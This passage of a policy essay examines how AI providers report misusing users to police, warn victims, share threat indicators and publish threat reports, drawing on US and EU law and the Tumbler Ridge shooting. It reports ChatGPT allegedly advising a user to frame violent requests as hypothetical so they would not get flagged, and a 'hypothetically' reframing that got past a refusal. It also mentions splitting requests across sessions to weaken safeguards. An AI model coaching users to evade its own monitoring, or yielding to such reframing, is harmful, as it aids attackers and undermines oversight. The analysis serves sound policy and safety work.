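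A new law that copied the banks' secrecy rule whole would do harm. The rule, which forbids telling the subject of a report about it, makes sense while police trace a fraudster's money. In the spyware case, however, the suspected account may belong to a software company whose key the spies stole. The rule would leave that company using the stolen key, and it might also stop the provider from warning the organisations whose files the spies were copying.

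## When to report a user to the police unasked

Most frauds and spying operations trigger none of these reporting duties, so the provider has to decide for itself whether to report the user to the police. Such a voluntary report is called a *referral*. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what a referral may contain. Within those limits, companies choose their own thresholds for making referrals, and the most detailed thresholds concern violence.

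### What US law permits

Section 2702 of the Act, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a company that offers a communication or storage service to the public from knowingly giving anyone the contents of its users' communications. The company also may not give a government body its records about those users. If the Act covers AI providers, which is likely but unsettled, a provider can volunteer any of this information to the police only if an exception applies.

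| Exception | Content | Non-content records | Who may receive the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes | Government bodies |
| Protecting the provider's own rights or property | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Consent | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Found inadvertently and appears to concern a crime | Yes | No | Law enforcement |
| No reason needed | No | Yes | Anyone except a government body |

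Providers rely on the emergency exception for threats of violence. The provider must believe in good faith that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay". The person in danger can be anyone, including the user, and the exception applies even if the provider turns out to be wrong. Until 2002, the provider had to "reasonably" believe that the danger was "immediate", but Congress dropped both words, according to the amendment notes published by GPO (2010), the US government's printing office. There still has to be an emergency, but the law does not require a company to wait until violence is imminent.

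The Act defines a government body as a federal, state or local body in the US, so the emergency exception, read literally, does not let a US company send a user's chats straight to police in Canada or France. A provider worried about somebody there may be in a stronger legal position if it gives the chats to the FBI and asks it to pass them on.

The exception for the provider's own rights or property covers crimes against the provider, such as paying for a subscription with a stolen card or breaking into its systems. The disclosure must be "necessarily incident" to protecting the provider. In *United States v. McLaren* (1997), a Florida court interpreting similar words in the federal wiretapping statute looked for a substantial connection between a phone company's monitoring and the fraud against it. A provider would struggle to show that connection when the only victim is another company.

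The exception for content found inadvertently seems more likely to allow reports of fraud, because it requires neither an emergency nor a minimum amount of harm. An engineer who comes across a forged passport while repairing a database can send it to the police. But a safety reviewer who opens a chat because a classifier flagged it for fraud was looking for fraud. The provider could argue that it was enforcing its own rules and found the crime by chance, but this is hard to maintain when the rule prohibits that crime. A company that monitors its service carefully may therefore have less freedom to report a fraud than one that finds it by accident.

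This exception covers only content, so a provider could give the police an incriminating conversation and still need a subpoena before telling them whose account it came from.

This Act lets a provider give records to "any person other than a governmental entity" without a reason. As far as the Act is concerned, a provider could tell a bank the name and card details on a fraudster's account, although it could not volunteer them to a detective. The bank could then pass them to the police, but if the police had arranged this, a judge might treat it as evading the Act.

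### What a provider could volunteer in the two invented cases

Suppose the provider in the invoice case is American and finds the account after the defrauded firm complains. The emergency exception would not apply, even if the offender were still sending invoices to a dozen other firms, because nobody is in physical danger. The provider also did not find the chat inadvertently, since it was looking for it.

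The offender paid with a stolen card, though, which makes the provider a victim too. It can report the card fraud and hand over the records that prove it. The forged invoice adds little to that proof, so the provider would probably have to leave the conversation out of its report. It can also preserve everything, tell the firm to go to the police, and explain to the police which legal order they need. This is less than a full referral, but it may be enough for the police to get the order before the logs expire.

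Some frauds involve an emergency. If a blackmailer's target is talking about suicide, or a scammer is threatening to hurt someone who won't pay, a provider that sees this can disclose the information related to the danger.

In the spyware case, a lot depends on whose key the spies used. If they stole it from the small software company, that company is the subscriber and can consent to the release of its account records. It can probably also consent to the release of the contents if the provider counts as a storage service. For a communication service, the Act requires the consent of the sender or recipient, and here both may be spies. The theft also harms the provider, because the spies are using its service without permission, so the provider has a fair claim to be protecting its own property.

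If the spies opened the account themselves under a false name and paid their bills, the provider has nobody to ask for consent and a weaker claim that it is protecting its property. It could still send connection times and IP addresses to a private security company such as Microsoft. Protecting its own service is probably also the best legal basis for a report like Anthropic's on the 2025 espionage campaign.

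### Referrals under EU data protection law

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for sending any personal data to the police, whether or not the data is content. That basis can be the vital interests of a person whose life is at risk, or the provider's legal obligation if Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a report.

To report a user for fraud, a provider would usually have to rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis. Under recital 50 of the GDPR's preamble, reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case counts as a legitimate interest. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in processing users' data to help the police prevent, detect and prosecute crime. A provider that finds a forged invoice while enforcing its own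 rules can probably report that one case, but it would need a statute authorising it to search European chats systematically for the police.

### Tumbler Ridge: the decision not to refer

Most of the argument about referrals comes from one case. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning".

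Employees then debated whether to tell the police. Some safety staff wanted to, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Company leaders decided the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold for reporting, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, Mother Jones (2026) reported in April. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

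OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it disagree about who made that decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes suits alleging that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

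OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. Once the attacker's name was public, it found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police as well.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), defended the June decision based on what the company could see at the time, but said that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. Under the company's current criteria, a user can pose an imminent risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

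O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting. If OpenAI had then reviewed recent bans, it might have referred the account before the shooting. It agreed to review past cases only in March, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the minister. In April, Altman told the town's residents in a letter to a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

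### What the chats reportedly contained

The public knew very little about the conversations for seven months, until Mark Follman of Mother Jones published an account on 24 September. He drew on what he called "significant portions" of the chat history and on several people with knowledge of the matter. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that Follman's article does not identify its sources.

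According to Follman, OpenAI closed the user's first account after she sought advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a well-known real shopping mall. She told ChatGPT about the ban from her second account. It explained why her earlier conversations had triggered a flag, and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT refused some requests, but in one case it declined a scenario about an attack on a college campus and then produced it when she added the word "hypothetically". On the day of the shooting, she asked what time of day earlier school attacks had happened.

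More allegations followed in November, including a report that ChatGPT had also helped with 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). OpenAI has not answered Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, OpenAI needs to explain why it again decided not to refer the user to the police; otherwise, the chatbot's advice on avoiding detection may have worked.

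It is hard to know whether a referral in June would have saved anyone. The police already knew the household. In 2023 they had gone to the home after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they had taken guns away and later returned them, though the guns used in the attack were different. She had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. An officer who received OpenAI's report might have added it to her file and done nothing. But the police would have learned, apparently for the first time, that a person with this history was asking about killing large numbers of people.

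The ban also warned the user that somebody was watching. One person in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

### The trouble with "imminent"

Read literally, OpenAI's threshold was not met in June 2025, because the attack was eight months away and therefore not imminent. But people often spend months planning mass shootings, and a rule that requires an attack to be imminent doesn't cover most of that time.

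The clearest sign of a user's intentions may come too late for a report to prevent an attack. Before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, the suspect had asked ChatGPT what legal consequences school shooters face and when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes before he opened fire, he asked how to make his shotgun ready to shoot. That message showed his intentions most clearly, but no reviewer could have read it and reached a police officer in three minutes. OpenAI identified his account after the attack and gave it to the police.

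OpenAI reported a Florida man for repeatedly describing plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. His case shows what a referral can do when a threat falls between these extremes and police have time to act.

OpenAI's revised criteria require less detail but keep the word "imminent", so they still depend heavily on how reviewers interpret that word. For violence, reviewers might do better to judge how serious and persistent the planning is, and leave the question of urgency to somebody who can check whether the user owns a gun. US law would allow some movement in that direction, since it no longer requires the danger to be immediate.

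### Published thresholds compared

Mother Jones notes that in August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a summary of its policy, which said it "may" refer a case to law enforcement if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, OpenAI had made the wording firmer, saying "we notify law enforcement" when it sees an imminent and credible risk. The August summary excluded self-harm cases from referral to protect users' privacy. Neither text has a rule for fraud or espionage.

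OpenAI publishes counts of the emergency requests it receives from police, but those counts do not include the referrals its own reviewers make unasked. O'Leary's letter includes a commitment to work on transparency about referrals, which would help show whether the new criteria have changed anything.

Anthropic published a similar exception in a 2025 version of its policy on government requests. It would disclose user information in an emergency that might result in imminent physical harm or death. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, reports that Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to share data with police proactively since 8 July 2026. Anthropic had already gone beyond the emergency exception when it reported the 2025 espionage campaign.

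Google's terms are the broadest and vaguest. Under them, the company may report violations to the authorities, according to *Google may report violations to authorities* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms and found a similar clause at 270 of the 343 platforms it follows. On its face, such a clause could cover a forged invoice or a spy's commands. Users can't tell from it when Google would make a report, and a clause in a privacy policy does not by itself satisfy section 2702.

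OpenAI has published no threshold for when it will report fraud to the police, and other providers say at best that they may do so. The companies could write a threshold for their own dealings with fraud victims, but for content held in the United States, they could not simply copy the rule for violence and replace "harm" with "loss" unless Congress first added an exception.

Business accounts further limit all these policies, because a referral policy cannot help if nobody at the provider sees the conversation. Mother Jones reports that more than nine million people use ChatGPT on business plans, and an AI expert told the magazine that companies often sell such plans by promising to look at a client's accounts only in exceptional circumstances. A specialist in assessing threats of violence described about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about workplaces.

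### Mandatory reports on the banking model

After the shooting, Canadian authorities promised to make technology companies report threats. The broadest requirement would copy the rule for banks, which must report even suspicions. Its supporters do not trust a company to weigh a stranger's safety against its own reputation. An American threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that organisations worry about reporting someone wrongly and "talk themselves out of it", even after writing down the concern.

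Diab, a Canadian law professor, makes the fullest case against such a duty in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* He accepts that Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious payments, but he argues that a chatbot company is less able than either to judge who is dangerous. People use chatbots to write crime novels, play violent games and vent about their bosses. Health professionals find it hard to identify dangerous people even when they know a patient's psychiatric history and access to weapons, and an AI company has only the words in the chat.

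A provider's lack of context is a strong argument against asking it to predict who will attack, but a weaker one against asking it to pass on the information it has. The lack of context is partly a reason to involve somebody who has it. At Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the mental health calls and the guns, while OpenAI had the conversations about mass killing, and nobody could combine the two.

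The number of reports is a more serious difficulty. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day. If a duty to report suspicions led providers to send the police one query in a million, the police would get 2,500 reports a day, or more than 900,000 a year. If ten of that year's reports came from people who would go on to attack someone, they would make up about one report in 91,000. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that police have also failed to act on reports that were right.

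Some commentators would send the reports to an independent commission, whose trained staff would decide what the police should see. Diab replies that such a body would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. But OpenAI was already scanning them. Its software flagged the account in June 2025, though no law required it to, and human reviewers had read the chats before anyone debated a referral. A commission could have received that case without any new surveillance. However, fines for failing to report could push companies to scan more and send whatever they found, much as they do with borderline images.

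### A narrow duty for credible and imminent violence

A narrower law would require a report only when a human reviewer concludes that someone is about to commit serious violence. A similar duty exists in American medicine. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

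This would keep most false alarms away from the police and leave most users' privacy intact, since someone would already have read the few chats concerned. But OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was a credible and imminent risk, and its leaders concluded that the account did not meet it, so a statute with the same wording would not have required them to report it. A legislature that wants the next such case reported has to define the danger more broadly and accept more mistaken reports.

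A mistaken report may lead to a police visit that frightens a family or makes things worse for someone who is already desperate. OpenAI cited the distress of unnecessary police involvement as one reason for its caution. Reporting only threats against others does not fully solve this, because the person making the threat may also be suicidal. Suicidal feelings are common among mass shooters, and Van Rootselaar had a history of them.

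Diab expects users who fear a police report to change what they tell a chatbot or to say nothing. He does not measure the effect, but if he is right, safety would suffer along with privacy. Strangers can notice and report a threat on social media, but only the company can see one in a private chat, and it loses that warning sign if the user moves to a model running on a home computer.

### A duty to have a policy and follow it

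The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy that falls between a duty to report and no duty at all. Chatbot providers would have to maintain, disclose and follow a policy for escalating signs of violence. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police. Providers would keep their discretion over material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and might direct some people in crisis to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor, and their legal compliance would depend on whether they carried out their policy in good faith.

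Such a law would let outsiders check a company's conduct against its own statements. If it had applied in June 2025, a regulator could have asked for the record of the staff debate and seen who overruled whom. It would also reduce the incentive to send the police too many reports, because a company would not face a penalty for every threat it misjudged.

The obvious objection is that companies would write policies they could easily keep. A published policy can also be inadequate. OpenAI published its summary in August 2025, before the second account was found, and nothing in it would have prompted another review of the first account. The word "specific" in the NYU proposal is also a step back from OpenAI's present criteria, which no longer require the user to name a target or a time. A regulator with power to set a minimum standard would answer both points, but the state would then be involved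 again in deciding what companies report.

Two American states have enacted a version of this idea for suicide, though neither requires operators to call the police. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for such users since November 2025.

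### Leaving the choice to companies

Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards, drawn up with police and mental health professionals. His model is the assurances the minister obtained from Altman in March, and he wants similar agreements with the other large providers. Such standards could be in place quickly, and the parties could change them when they worked badly.

A voluntary agreement would also leave the final decision with the company. OpenAI made the last such decision with experts, reviewers and a written threshold already in place, and it publicly revised its approach only after eight people had died. Outsiders could enforce little if a company lost interest in the agreement, and small providers that never signed would not be bound by it. Leaving the decision to companies is easier to defend for fraud, because a mistaken accusation can ruin a business, the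 victim can usually complain to the police without help, and a few weeks' delay leads to financial losses rather than deaths.

For violence, the record so far favours requiring AI providers to have and publish a reporting policy over leaving the decision to their discretion, provided that somebody outside the company can reject a weak policy. All of these proposals were written with shootings in mind, and none would lead the provider to report the fraud in the invoice case to the police.

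### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would enact a Digital Safety Act and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) describes a duty on chatbot companies to act "responsibly", with measures against harmful content and crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The law would cover services above a certain number of users, which regulations will set later.

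The bill addresses police referrals mainly by letting the commission issue guidance on when services should communicate with law enforcement, a power described in GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*, which was written for a network of advertising lawyers. Reporting users to the police is not among the four main duties GALA lists. The bill would require social media platforms to preserve certain content for investigations, but GALA does not list that duty for chatbots, whose records may matter just as much.

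Companies that break the new rules could pay up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. They could defend themselves by showing due diligence, which would presumably be easier for a company that had followed the commission's guidance on contacting the police. The guidance might therefore influence companies without being compulsory.

Pressure for stronger rules grew after the September report on the chats. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, notes that it was unclear whether Prime Minister Mark Carney was promising a separate law or referring to Bill C-34. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new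 year. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, says he is open to changes, and the government has enough votes to decide which ones pass.

The committee has spent much of its time on a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and on the definition of hate speech. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears platforms will suppress lawful but controversial expression to avoid fines. The same fear of fines could lead platforms to report too many users to the police if the guidance is vague. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on the bill and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

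American providers would also have to comply with section 2702 when following any Canadian guidance. They could follow advice to report threats to life, if necessary through the FBI. If the commission advised them to send suspected fraudsters' chats to the RCMP, they would need another exception in the US statute, and for most frauds there isn't one.

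## Telling victims, other companies and the public

A provider that is not allowed to send a fraudster's chats to the police can still warn the people he is defrauding, if it can work out who they are. Offenders sometimes supply that information themselves. One Cambodian network posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men and had ChatGPT write status reports on its targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reproduces part of one, with details blacked out. The status report lists each victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI therefore had a list of people to warn, with an estimate of how much each could still lose. Its account of the case does not mention warning any of them.

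### Finding and reaching victims

In other frauds, the provider can read the conversations without knowing who the victims are. Some users of the Chinese studio's dating apps told the apps' Claude personas about serious illness or acute distress. But the studio held their accounts, and Apple and Google were better placed to reach anyone who had paid through an app store. Anthropic told both companies which identities the studio used to publish its apps. Anthropic does not report that anyone contacted the users.

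Organisations are easier to reach, because most have somebody responsible for security. Anthropic says it worked with victims as well as the authorities after the ShinyHunters thefts. In the 2025 espionage case, it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", but did not explain when it considers a warning appropriate. When thieves take data about millions of people, the provider can tell the company that held the data, which usually has its own legal duty to inform customers.

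A warning has to be fast to prevent much harm. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Another intruder used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider could send a short notice once it has checked that an organisation was a real target, and follow up with details. If it waits until it has mapped the whole campaign, it will mostly be telling people about losses that have already happened. The notice should make clear whether the logs show a plan, an attempt or a confirmed break-in.

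In the invoice case, the firm knows about its loss before the provider finds the account. The account may also contain invoices for other firms that have not paid yet, and phoning them could save more money than anything the provider does for the first victim. In the spyware case, the account may hold only the names of infected machines, which the security team that found the spyware may be able to match to organisations.

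### What a warning can say

No general US or EU law requires an AI provider to warn a stranger whom one of its users has targeted. The Stored Communications Act probably stops an American provider from telling a victim what the user typed. Without naming the user or quoting a prompt, a notice could tell a firm that somebody may have targeted it with false payment instructions in March, and that it should phone its suppliers to confirm any new bank details. The notice could also say that the provider has preserved its records and explain how the police can request them.

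Such a message could easily look like another scam. A second Cambodian group used ChatGPT to pose as law firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, offering to recover money for people who had lost some. OpenAI found that the group also produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. People who have seen such fraud have good reason to distrust an unexpected email from an AI company. The provider may do better to send the warning through the victim's bank or the messaging service the scammers used.

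A warning can itself endanger some victims. Anthropic found that people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had used Claude to imitate a real activist on Telegram and talk to his contacts inside Iran. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people there. A message from an American company could incriminate one of those people if the Iranian authorities searched their phone. It would be safer to approach the activist himself, or a digital-security group that already knows how to reach people in Iran. Anthropic's account mentions bans but no warnings.

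Police who are tracing a suspect may also ask a provider to delay notifying others. A few days' delay does little harm when the money is already gone, but if spies are still in a victim's network, they can copy many files in that time.

### Sharing indicators with other companies

An AI provider can close an account, but it needs other companies to take down a website or remove an app from a phone. It mostly sends those companies *indicators*, which are technical details such as domains, file hashes and IP addresses that let them recognise the same attacker.

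In the dating-app case, Anthropic published the studio's domains, the address of a server that relayed its traffic and the technical names of two apps. It published only an outline of how the apps had got past store review, and gave the details to Apple and Google. It also told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. OpenAI similarly shared its findings on the Cambodian network that WhatsApp had reported, according to *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

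Some indicators stay useful much longer than others. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, partly because all of them ran from a single hosting deployment. The agency could replace a blocked domain in minutes, but the deployment's identifier exposed the whole network. File hashes were of little use against the Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever antivirus software recognised it, so other companies need a description of how such a group behaves.

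The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities in frontier AI systems, threats involving them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An AI-run espionage campaign fits that description, and a new method of getting any model to forge documents might, but a forged invoice does not. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google helped to found in 2024, is a separate channel for fraud that pools signs of scams, such as malicious web addresses. Companies also contact each other directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about banned users who kept returning.

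In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits and most antitrust claims when they share threat indicators for a cybersecurity purpose. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a provider can send indicators to the federal government even where the Stored Communications Act would otherwise prevent it. Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it in November and then extended it only to 30 September 2026. A provider therefore has to check that the Act is in force on the day it shares indicators. If the Act has lapsed, earlier sharing stays protected, but new sharing depends on ordinary privacy and competition law.

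Even when it is in force, the Act covers threats to computer security, not fraud in general. The command server in the spyware case would qualify as an indicator. A fraudster's bank account number probably would not, unless he had also tricked someone into defeating a security control, for example by giving up a password.

The Act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Two AI companies can tell each other that a certain address is sending malicious requests, but agreeing not to serve a particular reseller is much riskier, especially if the reseller competes with them. Each company should make its own decision about the account.

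Privacy law limits the details providers can share. The Act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat, and under the GDPR an IP address or email address can be personal data. An address may also belong to a commercial VPN or to a business whose key somebody stole. If ten companies block it without checking, one provider's mistake shuts an innocent customer out of ten services. Sharing each address with an expiry date and a note on how sure the provider is would reduce that risk.

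### Threat reports compared

Many companies that receive no private warning learn about an attack from a *threat report*, a provider's public account of misuse it has found and stopped. Anthropic tends to collect many cases in one long document. OpenAI has also published cases singly or in pairs during 2026. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, August 2026) describes one of these cases, in which a Russian network promoted a fake "sovereignty" index. Google's *AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 draws on misuse of its Gemini models and its wider security research.

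| | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, scam cases in 2026 | Google, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company found the case | Its own detection | Mostly its own investigations; outside tips in a few cases | A WhatsApp tip in one case; unexplained in two others | Monitoring of Gemini and security research |
| Indicators | None | For most hacking and influence cases; none for weapons or biology | Names of fake services | In a collection for registered users |
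| Who was responsible | A Chinese state-sponsored group, under Anthropic's own label | Some companies, agencies and aliases | Usually only a country or region | Names the security industry already uses, such as APT42 |
| Main omissions | Victims' names and technical details | Most victims; scientists, institutions and countries in the biology cases | Victims' identities | Individual accounts and most targets |
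| Delay | About two months after detection | Up to about nine months after disruption | Some months | About six weeks to four and a half months after the activity |

A company can easily defend waiting nine months to publish a case study on propaganda methods, but waiting that long to share the address of a server that criminals are still using is hard to justify. Companies can share the address immediately and publish the case study later.

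### Could anyone check the November 2025 report?

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained no indicators and described ordinary tools that existing products could detect. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes his post: "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another consultant, who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to the site's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduced.

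Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements, but had chosen not to give them to the public. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint. However, the targets included chemical manufacturers, and any without such an agreement could not search their own records for the attackers' addresses.

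Outsiders also had no way to check who was responsible. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and their targets matched the interests of China's security ministry. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Many people outside China keep the same hours, so the overlap in infrastructure is probably the best evidence, but only Anthropic and its partners could examine it.

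Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted it to share prompts, code samples and examples of failure too. She argued that without them, defenders could not tell which tasks AI had actually sped up.

The September 2026 report answers much of Beaumont's complaint. It lists indicators for the Russian espionage group, the ShinyHunters affiliates and several other attackers, and it names the Russian group's malware. Some findings also match work by outsiders. Anthropic's description of a surveillance product from the vendor S2T fits a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had obtained and written about in 2023, so readers can check the description without having to trust Anthropic.

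However, Anthropic gives no indicators for a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Easterly's question also remains largely open. Anthropic describes many of Claude's failures and refusals, but only the company has the full transcripts, so nobody else can measure how much AI helped. An independent reviewer could check this using a sample of the transcripts, without publishing anyone's chats.

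### Marketing, imitators and the wrongly named

Klein estimated that the 2025 campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Because his company sells AI models, the estimate serves as advertising as well as a warning. The press can make such claims sound even more impressive. CyberScoop's first article reported that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins among roughly 30 targets. Ten months later, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, a number that includes some the group had only scanned or planned to attack. To avoid this, a company could state the number of confirmed break-ins in the first sentence of its announcement.

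The reports also include many findings that would make poor advertising. Anthropic rates influence operations on a six-step scale of how far they spread, and put the Kenyan political posts in the lowest category. OpenAI observed that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more than the use of AI.

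Readers should be more careful when a report serves the company's other interests. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed Chinese accounts that had generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate legitimate, but it needs data centres, and a politician could use the finding to dismiss residents who have the same complaint and no link to China. Anthropic was likewise accusing competitors when it said that Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had copied Claude's abilities. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are reasons to let outsiders examine the evidence.

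Publication can help imitators too. Anthropic reported that an Iranian user's openly malicious requests failed nine times out of ten, but that Claude's safeguards were less reliable when he split the work into smaller sessions. Both criminals and other AI companies can learn from that. Software researchers usually give the maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it. It is unclear whether Anthropic did the same when it explained how Moonshot had extracted Claude's hidden reasoning, since it was still "introducing new methods" to stop the technique.

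A mistaken accusation can do lasting damage. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of scientists, institutions and countries because it feared for the scientists' safety and did not claim that they intended harm. It was less cautious in the hacking cases, where it left out the names of two Chinese undergraduates but gave their province, their field of study, one student's former employer and the company where that student was seeking a job. Classmates could probably identify him, and if Anthropic had the wrong person, he would have no easy way to prove it.

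Naming an organisation can also hurt people who were deceived by it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, exposed a fake research centre that Russians ran in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes the company's finding that the centre's local employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Without that sentence, the employees might have had trouble finding another job. Providers could also ask a company for its response before naming it, as journalists do, if this would not endanger an investigation.

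### What frontier AI laws require

Threat reports are voluntary. Several new laws require the largest developers to tell a government about certain incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
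| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice for these models | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | A state office | The EU's AI Office | National regulators |

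Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The other categories are death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's amended law largely follows these definitions.

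A customer's misuse can therefore count, but almost none of the cases in the threat reports would. The invoice fraud caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 requires. The 2025 espionage campaign caused no known deaths, and the law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In this one, people approved the important steps. The virology platform was potentially far more dangerous, but nobody has reported any harm from it.

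The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The defrauded firm's lawyer could argue that losing €400,000 is serious harm to property. The provider would reply that its system worked normally and that a criminal caused the loss. The provider would probably win, though the words "directly or indirectly" give the lawyer's argument some support.

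It is less clear whether espionage against a ministry is reportable. The code of practice asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and Anthropic took twice that long to map the 2025 campaign. A provider that considered the attack reportable would have to send what it knew and add the rest later.

None of these laws replaces a warning to victims or the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, so an organisation that spies had broken into might never learn that the provider had told the state.

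### When the provider's own model is responsible

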